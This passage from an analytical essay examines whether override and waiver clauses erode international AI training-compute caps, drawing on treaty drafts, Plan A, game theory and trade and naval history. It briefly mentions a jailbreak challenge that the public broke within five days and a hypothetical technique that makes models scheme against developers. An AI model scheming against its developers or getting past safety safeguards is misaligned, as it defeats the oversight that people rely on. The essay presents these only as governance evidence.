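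Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus makes the agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax it. This is true when only one of the two governments wants to relax it, but either government could also veto lowering a threshold that is too high. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for three years, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 27 × 10^24 today. The draft restricts research into better algorithms to slow this trend, and the technical body can test new models to see whether the limits need to change. Still, a government that wanted to train more capable AIs under the existing cap could veto any reduction and would not need a waiver.

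The United States and China can together change almost anything in the agreement. An amendment takes effect as soon as the Executive Council reaches consensus on it. The Council must send proposed amendments to all the parties, with the reasons and expected effects, but the other parties have no vote and the draft sets no minimum waiting period. The two governments could apparently raise the cap a hundredfold on the day they circulated the proposal. The draft says that revisions should serve the agreement's purposes, but a state that thought one did not would have to complain to the Executive Council.

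A joint relaxation would also deprive other states of a remedy. Article XII authorises parties, as a last resort, to use cyber operations, seizure of chips and even military strikes against a state working toward superintelligence in violation of the agreement. A training run that the Council has allowed does not break a threshold, so other states would have to argue that it violated the general ban on developing superintelligence.

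Scher and colleagues suggest conditions under which governments might lift the restrictions, including a years-long record of solving the problems that make models misaligned, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI. The Council could ignore these conditions because they appear in the explanatory part of the paper and not in the articles on thresholds and amendment.

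### What changed from the earlier draft

An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same numerical thresholds, but its Council has fifteen states, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members.

| Decision | Earlier treaty draft | November 2025 agreement |
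|---|---|---|
| Run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The treaty's agency reviews a report; its silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless it asks for more time | Both inspectors must approve in writing |
| Carveout, including for runs above 10^24 FLOP | Two-thirds vote of the Council | The technical body authorises it; either state may veto |
| Change to a threshold | Majority vote of the Council | The technical body makes it; either state may veto |
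| Emergency change after 30 days | Lapses without a majority vote | Lapses unless both states approve |
| Amendment | Every party must accept it, or, if the Council recommends it, no party rejects it within 90 days | Consensus of the Council |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice | 12 months' notice |

The later draft is stricter about ordinary runs, because a lack of response now counts as a refusal. It also stops other states from loosening the limits over the objection of the United States or China. Under the earlier draft, ten states made a quorum, so six votes could have raised the cap for everyone. An exception for a single activity needed a two-thirds majority, so the Council could more easily have raised the general limit than granted an exception to it.

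The earlier draft, though, gave much stronger protection against a joint decision by the two powers. The United States and China would have needed four more votes even at a meeting with the bare quorum, and any party could have blocked an amendment. Scher and colleagues explain that the change reflects the two countries' lead in AI and makes the agreement more flexible by reducing the number of decision-makers. The annotations to the earlier draft had already noted that governments might not trust a central organisation with so much authority. A Council of fifteen might never have been created, but the narrower one requires every other state to accept in advance whatever the two decide.

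The strict withdrawal rules are unchanged. The agreement has no end date, and a state may withdraw only if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During its year of notice, it must help certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI, and must give up or disable its large chip clusters. It remains exposed to protective actions after it leaves. A government acting alone would therefore lose its AI industry to escape the cap, while two governments acting together could lift the cap and keep their AI industries.

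### Plan A and its limits

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a race to build AI ends in disaster. It published a sequel on 9 July 2026, which Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised as a call to slow everything down. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the sequel's plan, Plan A, as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

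The deal begins with a temporary pause in AI capabilities research, according to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*. Development then resumes under supervision. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the plan, describe its central rule as a verified ban on runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems improve AI faster than people can follow. A body called the Consortium steers progress toward larger training runs, which governments can monitor, rather than better algorithms, which spread easily. The plan also bans further advanced open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

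The plan is designed to loosen its limits step by step. According to the same summary, it avoids a permanent pause because such a pause would probably fall apart within years or decades, after which the race would resume, perhaps in worse conditions. The plan therefore depends heavily on who decides when to take each step.

The plan relies on two mechanisms to keep governments from cheating. First, AI research is public, and governments can see how everyone uses large amounts of computing power. Second, each of the two powers can destroy the other's AI chips if it is willing to lose its own. The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

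*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a post from July 2026, gives the most detailed criticism of how the parties would make decisions. According to the post, there is plenty of detail on how regulators within a country might bind companies, but basically none on how governments would decide what to permit, with no vote, agreed grounds or referee. If that is right, the United States and China can lift any limit by agreeing to, without having to follow a set procedure.

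The critic's main example is a passage of the plan set in 2031. A Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning on the job from small amounts of data. Because research is public, companies and nonprofits everywhere soon learn of the results. The technique would be very valuable, but developers at that point base their safety arguments on studying models before release, and a model that keeps learning afterwards would undermine those arguments. Chinese regulators think the technique is fine, but American regulators and outside assessors want to ban it. The dispute goes to the two presidents, who "bargain and threaten" until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The regulators then work out the details.

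Under the plan, the world would generally ban training practices that a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe. In the 2031 story, a telephone call between leaders ends with a stricter rule, but continual learning would have gone ahead if the American president had wanted something else from China more. It is unclear from the passage whether the company must stop work while the leaders argue.

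### The dispute over decision procedures

The critic gives three reasons why this matters. First, an agreement is supposed to limit what power alone can decide. The World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system, for example, exists so that the stronger side does not automatically win trade disputes. Second, governments would hesitate to sign. If each can cripple the other's economy, each will want to know how they will handle lesser disagreements before it accepts that risk. Third, the Consortium in the story makes good decisions, including one to pause development again, but bargaining between powerful states gives no particular reason to expect good decisions.

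One of the plan's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had struck the right balance, but would gladly adopt a better governance structure if somebody proposed one that worked. The author added that even without one, public research and the mutual threat, with case-by-case bargaining over the rest, would be a significant improvement on the present. This fits Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, described the plan as a floor against which people can compare other proposals.

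The critic answered that the lack of structure would stop governments from adopting the plan. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch, and each side knows the other can see it. The equivalent signal for AI would come from a panel of experts, known for disagreeing, who concluded that danger had arrived or might have. A government could then expect its rival to use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

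Both sides have a point, because they are making different comparisons. No international limit exists today, so limits that two leaders can bargain away would be an improvement. Public research would also make it hard to relax a limit in secret, which neither the MIRI draft's carveouts nor a bare override clause can guarantee. But the critic's objection about adoption is a reason to doubt that governments would ever agree to such an arrangement, and the author's reply does not answer it.

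The critic also argues that the two governments would be especially likely to drop Plan A's privacy rule, which reserves some computing power for services that keep no record of what users ask, up to a worldwide cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents for the strongest guarantee. The plan has elaborate incentives to keep states from abandoning the mutual threat but, as far as the critic can tell, none to keep them from abandoning this rule. A commenter argued more generally that the people carrying out any plan that limits their power would prefer a similar version without the limit. The author accepted that governments could start with Plan A and switch to a more authoritarian version, but thought the alternatives had the same weakness.

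Limits can also erode without any decision. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan imagined an Indian company publishing a paper about a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter and that the paper omits details needed to reproduce the result. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints. By the time it raises the matter with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method, no disaster has happened, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight. A month later, new tests suggest the technique may make models more inclined to scheme against their developers, but by then everyone uses it. The commenter guessed that regulation of this kind would slow progress by no more than a factor of two, and had more faith in controls on chips and factories because they are physical objects.

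This is fiction, and it assumes that AI assistants would do little to help an overworked agency. But its description of tolerated breach is believable, and it points to the most important part of the plan. Another commenter, whose podcast had interviewed a co-author of the plan, said the co-author agreed that the "load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulators and that transparency would not be enough. According to the critic, governments have no common procedure for that part.

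### Conditions agreed in advance

Governments could agree in advance on conditions that, once met, would loosen the limits in an agreement, instead of bargaining over each relaxation. Finke calls these relaxation conditions in a 2026 paper on limiting frontier AI. Finke reviewed eight treaties or sets of treaties, covering nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the ozone layer and the climate. None of them specifies circumstances in which its purpose would count as achieved and the whole treaty would end. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave a treaty before its purpose is achieved.

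Finke rates seven types of condition against four criteria. One is accuracy, meaning the condition tracks whether the risks have really been dealt with, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. Another is verifiability, meaning everyone can tell when the condition has been met. The other two are how much freedom the condition leaves to states and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

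| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limits stay unless all parties consent to end them | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No harmful AI incidents for a period | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
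| Progress in preparedness, such as safety research | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body will specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke weights accuracy most heavily, followed by sovereignty. By those criteria, progress in preparedness looks like the best condition, but it is also the hardest to write down. Finke illustrates the difficulty with an experiment by Zou and colleagues (2025), who paid testers to find a way of making an AI system produce harmful content. After 3,000 hours in total, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had made the private test result its condition, states would have relaxed the limits because of a safeguard that failed in less than a week.

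The simpler conditions for lifting the limits also have weaknesses. If the condition is a period without AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose, and a quiet period under the limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them. If the condition is a global project that must include a particular state, that state can keep the limits in force by staying out. A fixed expiry date encourages developers to prepare for the day after it.

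Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision on when to relax the limits. The agreement would last five years, with its limits in force from the start. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, which must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke assumes that the signatories are China and the members of NATO, and suggests that a smaller group of them might decide if unanimity looked unlikely.

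This design splits the power to relax the limits between a body that proposes and states that consent, which gives the states less room to loosen them arbitrarily. They could still amend the agreement, but they would have to do so with their own organisation's proposed conditions in plain view. The design is weakest in a deadlock. If the two powers disagree, the cap stays in place indefinitely under the MIRI draft but eventually ends under Finke's. A government that wanted to escape Finke's cap could therefore reject every proposed condition, decline the extension and wait, without having to persuade anyone or allege an emergency.

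The two proposals also set different notice periods for withdrawal. Finke recommends four months, shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements in a study the paper cites, because a non-signatory might acquire enough chips to match the signatories. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period the signatories might fall behind before they were free to respond. If no non-signatory could realistically catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. The MIRI draft sets twelve months to give the other states time to make sure that the departing state cannot build anything dangerous.

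### Pauses agreed between companies

Companies could also agree on a pause among themselves, without waiting for governments. Suppose that the leading developers promise not to train above a certain scale for six months. Much would depend on how the promise allowed for exceptions:

- If they may resume whenever all of them agree, the promise has a bare override clause, and the companies that hold the power to waive it all lose money while it lasts.
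- If each may resume when any other does, the promise works like a set of competitor clauses, and one company can release the rest.
- If they may resume only when an independent auditor confirms that agreed safeguards are in place, the companies have handed over the power to waive.

The auditor makes a difference only if the companies cannot dismiss it or rewrite its criteria when it says no. The companies would also need to agree on what happens if the auditor reaches no decision, because a pause with a fixed end date would expire anyway.

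American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to promise each other a pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and a joint decision by competitors to hold back their products could fall under it whatever the motive. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition is harmful. A court might be more lenient toward a pause on dangerous training, but few companies would want to test this in court. They can ask the Department of Justice in advance whether it intends to challenge an arrangement, or ask Congress for an exemption.

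Companies that decide together when each may resume paused work have to discuss their plans, and could use the waiver to divide the market. If they instead report separately to an auditor who applies published safety criteria, they need not share commercial secrets with one another, and a waiver depends on safety rather than the group's interests. This would not by itself make the agreement lawful, but it would make it look much less like a cartel.

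### Talks and calls for a slower pace in 2026

Industry leaders have said repeatedly that they would like to slow down together. Finke notes that at the 2026 World Economic Forum the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which, according to the news agency ANI, proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

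Outside evaluators could become the auditors that a joint pause needs, though this pledge gives them access to the companies but no say over when development may continue. Before the autumn talks between the American and Chinese governments, the Center for American Progress, a policy institute, observed that a letter on pacing had not led either company concerned to formally pause. It thought key groups might not engage with the idea until one of the two governments made pacing a priority, or at least a possibility. OpenAI and Anthropic have since imposed delays on themselves, but these are not a joint pause, and each company can end its own delay without the other's consent.

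After a summit between Trump and Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither limits what anyone may train, so neither contains a rule that would need an exception. The agreement on military AI reported in November comes closer, because it concerns which decisions people must make themselves. The announcement states a principle, but does not settle whether either side could set that principle aside in a crisis, or would have to tell the other if it did.

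## Does a bare override clause erode the rule it qualifies?

Suppose that Washington and Beijing agreed on such a principle, or on a training compute cap, and added that they could set it aside together whenever they chose. The argument that this bare override clause would erode the rule has four premises:

1. A safety rule matters only when the parties it binds would rather not follow it.
2. In a race, pressure to relax the rule reaches both parties at once, so each one's consent is a weak check on the other.
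3. Third parties bear the risk and have no vote.
4. Each waiver makes the next easier to grant.

If all four are true, the parties set the rule aside under pressure, which is when people need it, and do so more easily each time. The rule can erode because the parties waive it more often than the danger justifies, or because they doubt it will last and comply less while it is still in force. Lost compliance is easier to overlook, since it can begin before anyone has granted a waiver.

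### When a rule matters

With one exception, a rule matters only to parties who would rather not follow it. A cap of 10^24 FLOP changes nothing while neither state wants a larger run. The exception is a state that would happily stay under the cap if it could count on the other to do the same. It needs the rule to know what to expect from the other state.

Game theorists usually model the harder case as a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two states each choose whether to keep the rule or break it. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that state gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by breaking the rule whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep it than if they both break it.

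These payoffs weaken the argument against override clauses. A waiver that frees both states cannot give either of them the 5. It lowers both payoffs from 3 to 1, so two governments that understood their position would refuse it. In a race between two states, each has a reason to cheat or to seek an exemption for itself alone, but no reason to release both.

Something else must therefore push them toward a joint waiver. A third country may be catching up with both. Their leaders may underestimate the danger or care too little about later years. Officials on each side may want their own run badly enough to accept the other side's. Or the two countries may be able to shift most of the danger onto other people, in which case they are better off without the rule and the game between them is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

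### Consent under shared pressure

Joint consent protects people only if one party tends to refuse when the other is wrong. Suppose each party wrongly approves a dangerous request with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, both approve 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of dangerous requests. If their errors are fully correlated, so that they always err together, both approve 20%, which is no better than letting one party decide alone. Over ten dangerous requests, the chance of at least one wrongful waiver is about 34% (1 − 0.96^10) with independent errors and about 89% (1 − 0.8^10) with fully correlated errors.

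The parties' errors can be correlated even if they never communicate. Suppose four in five dangerous requests arrive in calm times, when each party wrongly approves with probability 0.1. The fifth arrives during a panic, perhaps after news that an outside rival has begun a huge training run, and the probability rises to 0.6. Each party still errs 20% of the time on average, and each decides by itself. But both approve 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 8% of dangerous requests, twice the 4% rate for independent errors. If governments mostly ask for waivers during panics, which seems likely, the rate approaches 36%.

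Adding signatories does not help if they feel the same pressure. If three parties each wrongly approve 20% of dangerous requests and their errors are fully correlated, requiring all three signatures still lets 20% through. Adding one reviewer with the same error rate but independent errors lowers that to 4%.

The one advantage of correlation is that it reduces wrongful refusals. If each party wrongly refuses a harmless request with probability 0.2, two independent parties block 36% of harmless requests between them, while two fully correlated parties block 20%. Anyone who thinks blocking a medical model is as bad as approving a dangerous one has less reason to worry about shared judgement. For runs that might cause a catastrophe, wrongful approvals are clearly worse than wrongful refusals.

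Whether both governments face the same pressure depends on its source. A rival outside the agreement, or a discovery that makes large training runs more valuable, affects both, while an election or a lobbying campaign affects only one. Nobody has measured how much of the pressure in AI is shared.

### How doubt about a rule affects compliance

The prisoner's dilemma can also show how an unreliable rule affects parties who still obey it. Suppose the two states play repeatedly with a discount factor of 0.6, meaning each values a payoff in the next round at 0.6 of the same payoff now. Suppose also that if either state breaks the rule, neither follows it again.

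A state that keeps the rule gets 3 in every round, worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 7.5 in total. A state that breaks it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + 1.5 = 6.5. So both states comply without a court or police to make them.

Now add a chance *q*, in each round, that the two governments will waive the rule for good before the next. From then on each gets 1 per round, worth 2.5 in total. The value of keeping the rule, *V*, is then given by

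*V* = 3 + 0.6 × [(1 − *q*) × *V* + *q* × 2.5]

Breaking the rule is still worth 6.5, since doing so ends the rule anyway. Setting *V* equal to 6.5 gives *q* = 1/6. States therefore comply only while the chance per round that the rule lapses for good is below one in six. A state obeys today so that the other will show restraint tomorrow, and if that restraint is too unlikely, the state does better by cheating now.

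The two calculations fit together. Suppose that one dangerous request arrives per round and that a wrongful waiver ends the rule permanently.

| Correlation between the parties' errors | Both approve a dangerous request | At least one such approval in ten requests | Value of keeping the rule (breaking it is worth 6.5) | How sure each must be that the other will comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 34% | 7.22 | 58% |
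| 0.25 | 8% | 57% | 6.96 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 72% | 6.74 | 81% |
| 1 | 20% | 89% | 6.35 | Certainty is not enough |

In the table, the clause and each party's error rate stay the same, but compliance fails once the correlation passes about 0.8.

The last column matters because a state that complies while the other cheats gets 0 in that round. With no override clause, each state in this example should comply if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. Any chance of a permanent lapse raises that threshold, so the clause weakens the rule somewhat even when that chance is well below one in six.

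Laboratory evidence suggests that this damage is serious. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled experiments from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and about 157,000 choices. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability that the subjects knew, which is mathematically equivalent to a discount factor. Dal Bó and Fréchette sorted the games by whether cooperation was "risk dominant", meaning the better choice for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to defect in every round or to cooperate until one of them defects.

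By the seventh game, subjects cooperated in 56% of opening rounds when cooperation was risk dominant and in 16% when it was not. When cooperation was a possible equilibrium but not risk dominant, subjects cooperated about as rarely as in games played only once. In the example above, cooperation is exactly at the threshold for risk dominance when the rule is certain to last, so even a 4% chance of losing the rule leaves cooperation between the two states below that threshold.

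This result may apply less well to governments, because the effect grew as subjects gained experience. In their first game, subjects cooperated 54% of the time when cooperation was risk dominant and 36% when it was not, a much smaller gap than in later games. Two governments under the first AI treaty would also be first-time players, so their behaviour might follow the incentives only loosely.

### Temporary waivers and other omissions

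The model's most important omission is a temporary waiver, after which the rule returns. Suppose that in each round the two governments have a chance *q* of waiving the rule for that round only. A state that breaks the rule gains 2 now but loses the future benefit of mutual restraint. That benefit is 2 in each later round without a waiver, for an expected total of 3 × (1 − *q*) in today's terms. Compliance therefore holds as long as *q* is no more than one in three.

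That doubles the tolerable rate. With fully correlated errors and a 20% chance of a waiver in every round, keeping the rule is worth 6.9 and breaking it 6.5. A rule that is reliably restored after a waiver can therefore survive even when requiring consent provides no check. A bare override clause has no time limit, so the parties may forget or decline to restore the rule, which may do more harm than the ease of granting the waiver.

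But an AI model trained under a temporary waiver may help its owner build the next one, in which case the two states' payoffs do not return to what they were before. Real waivers of a compute cap probably fall somewhere between the two versions of the payoff model.

The threshold also depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.9, the rule can survive a 44% chance of permanent lapse per round, and at 0.5 it can survive none. One in six is therefore an illustration, not an estimate of what any treaty could withstand.

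The model also assumes that each state immediately detects the other's cheating. If detection took one round longer, cheating would be worth 8.9 and compliance 7.5, so the rule would fail even without an override clause. Where inspection is slow, the wording of the waiver clause is a minor problem. The model also treats every waiver as a mistake. A waiver that let researchers develop a vaccine at little risk would make the agreement more valuable and give both states more reason to keep it.

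### People outside the bargain

The payoffs so far cover only the two states. Suppose a waived run would bring the United States and China benefits worth 10 and cause expected harm worth 30, spread evenly across the world's population. The two countries have about a fifth of that population, so they would bear about 6 of the harm and gain about 4 on net, while everyone else would lose about 24.

Both governments would approve this run because each would correctly conclude that it benefits its own country. Better judgement or greater independence would not stop them. Harm to third parties therefore undermines the check even when the two governments share no panic.

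The premise is weaker for the largest dangers. If the expected harm in the example were 100, the two countries would bear about 20 of it, and their own interest would be reason enough to refuse. Leaders who believed that a run might kill everybody would stop it without an outside vote. They would still need accurate information about the risk, and here again both countries could make the same mistake. Outsiders' lack of a vote matters most for risks that are moderate from the signatories' point of view.

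Hardware could give other states something like a vote on waivers. Scher and colleagues discuss two ways to make leaving an agreement harder. American and Chinese officials could install mutual kill switches in each other's chip clusters, or manufacturers could fit new AI chips with locks that disable them unless several parties keep renewing their approval. Kill switches would not help other states, because two governments that agree on a waiver would both leave the switches alone. Chip locks could help if a third state were one of the approving parties and could refuse to renew.

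### Whether one waiver leads to another

It is plausible that each waiver makes the next easier to grant, but there is little direct evidence of this in international agreements. The familiar example comes from inside a government agency, NASA, whose managers repeatedly waived a launch constraint on the space shuttle's booster seals before the *Challenger* accident of 1986. If waivers eroded a compute cap, they would do so partly in the same way that OpenAI's competitor clause is weakened, because each waived run would make the next seem to add less risk.

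A waiver can also make the next one harder if it ends badly or proves so burdensome that nobody wants to repeat it. Trade agreements offer a long record on waivers, which *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) uses to study escape clauses. The paper defines an escape clause as a provision that lets a country suspend its concessions without violating or ending the agreement. The main example is Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed most world trade before the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article XIX let a country raise trade barriers again when imports seriously injured one of its industries.

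Countries used GATT Article XIX slightly less often after 1984 than before, although its use should have grown if each waiver encouraged more. But countries that invoked it had to compensate the exporters they hurt or face retaliation, which may have discouraged its use. Over the same decades, the United States made more use of trade protections that carried no such obligation. That growth is consistent with waivers encouraging more waivers, but also with a simple preference for protection that didn't require compensation. The record is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

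The argument does not need this premise. Suppose each waiver raises the chance of approving the next request by ten percentage points. Over ten dangerous requests, the expected number of wrongful waivers rises from 2 to about 3.2 if the parties' errors are fully correlated, and from 0.4 to about 0.6 if they are independent. Precedent makes a bad clause worse, but it does not affect the chance of the first wrongful waiver, which depends on the parties' judgement and on whose interests they consider.

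### Whether the clause adds anything

A defender of override clauses can object that the clause does not create the weakness it is criticized for. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention already lets the parties to a treaty end it if they all consent, so a cap between two states lasts only as long as at least one of them wants to keep it, with or without a clause.

A bare override clause removes obstacles to lifting a cap. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and an amendment would normally go back to the Senate. A Senate that has approved a treaty with an override clause has arguably approved the clause's use in advance. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register their international agreements with the United Nations, which publishes them. An amendment must be registered, but a decision made by telephone under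 an existing clause probably does not have to be.

Delay also offers protection. Suppose two governments must both approve a request, but their errors are fully correlated, so the second signature adds no protection and they approve 20% of dangerous requests. If they had to confirm each approval months later, after the original pressure had passed, and their second judgement was independent of the first, they would approve only 4%.

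Finke considers a pessimistic case in which signatories cannot switch off one another's chips, and concludes that their main reason to comply would be to avoid the reputational damage of a violation. A state that uses an override clause does not violate the treaty, and because the treaty has not ended, its leaders can say that the cap is still in force.

Trade history supports the idea that an easy exit matters even when a harder one is available, since governments with several ways out mostly took the easier one. GATT members could use Article XIX, the escape clause, and did so about 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They could also impose antidumping duties, which penalise imports sold below "fair value" and require no compensation. According to Rosendorff and Milner, countries have done that more than 2,000 times since 1970. In the United States, escape clause cases never averaged more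 than eleven a year, while antidumping and related subsidy cases averaged 92 a year in the early 1980s.

This is not a clean test because Article XIX also required stronger proof of injury. Hansen and Prusa, whose figures Rosendorff and Milner cite for the American cases, think firms avoided the escape clause because they were less likely to win. Rosendorff and Milner reply that firms lost more often because relief cost the government more.

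The objection holds for some agreements. If two presidents make a deal without ratification, they can usually change it the same way, so an override clause saves them little effort. The objection also has force against the MIRI draft, whose two-member Council can amend the text by consensus. Removing a bare override clause improves a rule only if the ordinary way to change the rule is slower, more public or more demanding than using the clause.

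### Rules too rigid to sign or keep

A rule that nobody can waive can also fail. Rosendorff and Milner model two governments that negotiate a trade agreement and then decide in each round whether to honour it. Unforeseen events change how hard domestic firms press for protection from one round to the next. A government that would normally comply may give in when the pressure is unusually strong. If the only choices are to obey or break the agreement, one government will eventually break it and the cooperation will end.

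One proposed remedy is an escape clause that carries a penalty. A government under unusual pressure openly breaks the rule for a time, bears the penalty, and then complies again. Its partner does not retaliate, partly because it may want to use the clause itself one day. The institution's role is to confirm that the government has borne the penalty.

The penalty for using the override has to fall within a certain range, as the payoffs from the earlier example show. In an ordinary round, a state gains 2 by breaking the rule and loses future cooperation worth 3, so it complies. Suppose the gain rises to 4 in a rare crisis.

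| Price of using the escape clause | Ordinary round (gain of 2) | Crisis (gain of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
| 2.5 | Complies | Uses the clause, then returns |
| 5 | Complies | Breaks the agreement for good |

If the penalty for using the clause is 1, the agreement exists but nobody follows it. If the penalty is 5, no government ever uses the clause, and the first crisis ends the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner also find this pattern in monetary history. Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism, which tied currencies together within set bands, allowed fewer adjustments as monetary union approached, and Britain and Italy left it in 1992.

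Flexibility also makes agreements easier to conclude. The political scientist James Fearon argued that the longer states expect a deal to last, the harder they bargain over its terms. An escape clause lowers the stakes of that bargaining because no state is stuck with the terms forever. Rosendorff and Milner think that many countries would never have signed GATT without an escape clause. They support their model with examples but leave tests of it to later research. The model also assumes two identical countries, which is far from true of most negotiations about AI.

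They note that arms control treaties have mostly lacked escape clauses. Parties to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could withdraw, but could not temporarily suspend their obligations. They attribute this to leaders facing fewer surprises at home, because the public and interest groups take little part in arms control and the military often sits in on the negotiations. An AI cap would more closely resemble a trade agreement, since it would restrain large companies with investors, employees and lobbyists. Finke adds that governments' views of AI probably change faster than their views on other subjects, so they will want a plausible way out and may violate an agreement that lacks one.

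This is a good argument for letting governments waive an AI rule, but not for a bare override clause. Rosendorff and Milner hold that a clause governments can use without giving anything up "vitiates" the agreement because they invoke it all the time. A bare override clause is of this kind, and the only check on its use is the other party's consent.

In their model, each country comes under pressure independently, so a government seeking consent would usually be asking a partner that was not under pressure. They say that allowing both to come under pressure at once would not change their main result. That is plausible if using the clause carries a penalty, because each government would still incur it. But a consent requirement would no longer restrain either government, because a partner in the same crisis will agree.

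Even requiring compensation may not deter states from using an override clause. Under GATT, the country using the clause owed compensation to its partner. If two states waived a compute cap together, they would owe each other the same amount, and these obligations would cancel out. To deter a joint waiver, the states would have to compensate third parties or give up something neither could get back, such as chips that both agreed to destroy.

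### A leader and a laggard

Consent is a much better check when the parties want different things. Two parties can never jointly approve more requests than the more reluctant one would approve alone, however correlated their errors are. If one state approves every dangerous request and the other approves only 5%, the joint approval rate is 5%. Over ten dangerous requests, the chance of at least one wrongful waiver is still 40%, compared with 89% for two equally willing states with fully correlated errors.

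The United States and China are the most likely signatories of an AI cap, and Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A cap on computation most restrains the state with more chips, so the United States would have more to gain from lifting it, and China would have reason to refuse. One of Plan A's authors made a related point in a comment on the critical post *AI 2040*, that the party falling behind has more reason to want a deal than the leader.

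However, the leader may be able to get a laggard to drop its refusal by offering trade concessions, access to chips, or approval of a run the laggard wants. Third parties gain nothing from such a bargain, and because a bare override clause requires no grounds, the two governments can make it without claiming that the leader's run is safe.

The gap between the United States and China may also close. The critic of Plan A was unsure whether the American lead would grow or shrink, and noted that China already leads in electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies that matter to an AI industry. If China caught up, the two governments would have similar stakes and fear the same outside rivals, so their joint consent would be close to a single decision.

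## Arms limits that one party could lift alone

Arms control has included several limits that one government could lift without asking anyone. In the 1930s the naval powers used escalator clauses, which let a party exceed an agreed limit if another state exceeded it. From 1958 to 1961 the nuclear powers stopped testing without agreeing how the pause would end. Later treaties on nuclear weapons and missile defence contained withdrawal clauses.

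### The escalator clause of 1930

Five powers signed the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* in London in April 1930. Only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan accepted Part III, which capped the tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines that each could have at the end of 1936. The destroyer cap was 150,000 tons each for the United States and the Commonwealth, and 105,500 for Japan. France and Italy did not accept Part III, so they could keep building these ships while Britain's tonnage was capped.

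Article 21 therefore let a party exceed a cap if it judged that new construction by a state outside Part III had materially affected its national security. It had to tell the other two how much it would add, in which category and why, but it did not have to prove anything or wait for a reply. The others could then make a proportionate increase in the same category, and consultation came afterwards.

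Britain used Article 21 in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its cap, according to *Over Age Warships*, a news report of that month. By early September the United States had told Britain that it would "very reluctantly" do the same, as the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) reported, and Japan had announced that it would keep extra destroyers and submarines to match. Article 21 allowed Japan about 28,000 tons of extra destroyers but no extra submarines.

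In December the British government considered using the clause again to save five old cruisers. Sir Samuel Hoare, the minister for the navy, told Parliament that the international situation had deteriorated and that no power would want to scrap serviceable ships at such a moment (Hansard, 1936). Article 21 required new construction by an outsider, so this reason was broader than the article allowed, but Hoare reported that the United States would not object.

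These exceptions did little harm, because Part III expired on the day the caps fell due. But within two months of one party claiming an exception, the other two had done the same. Since all three wanted to keep their ships, none had much reason to examine the grounds closely.

### Four ways out of the 1936 treaty

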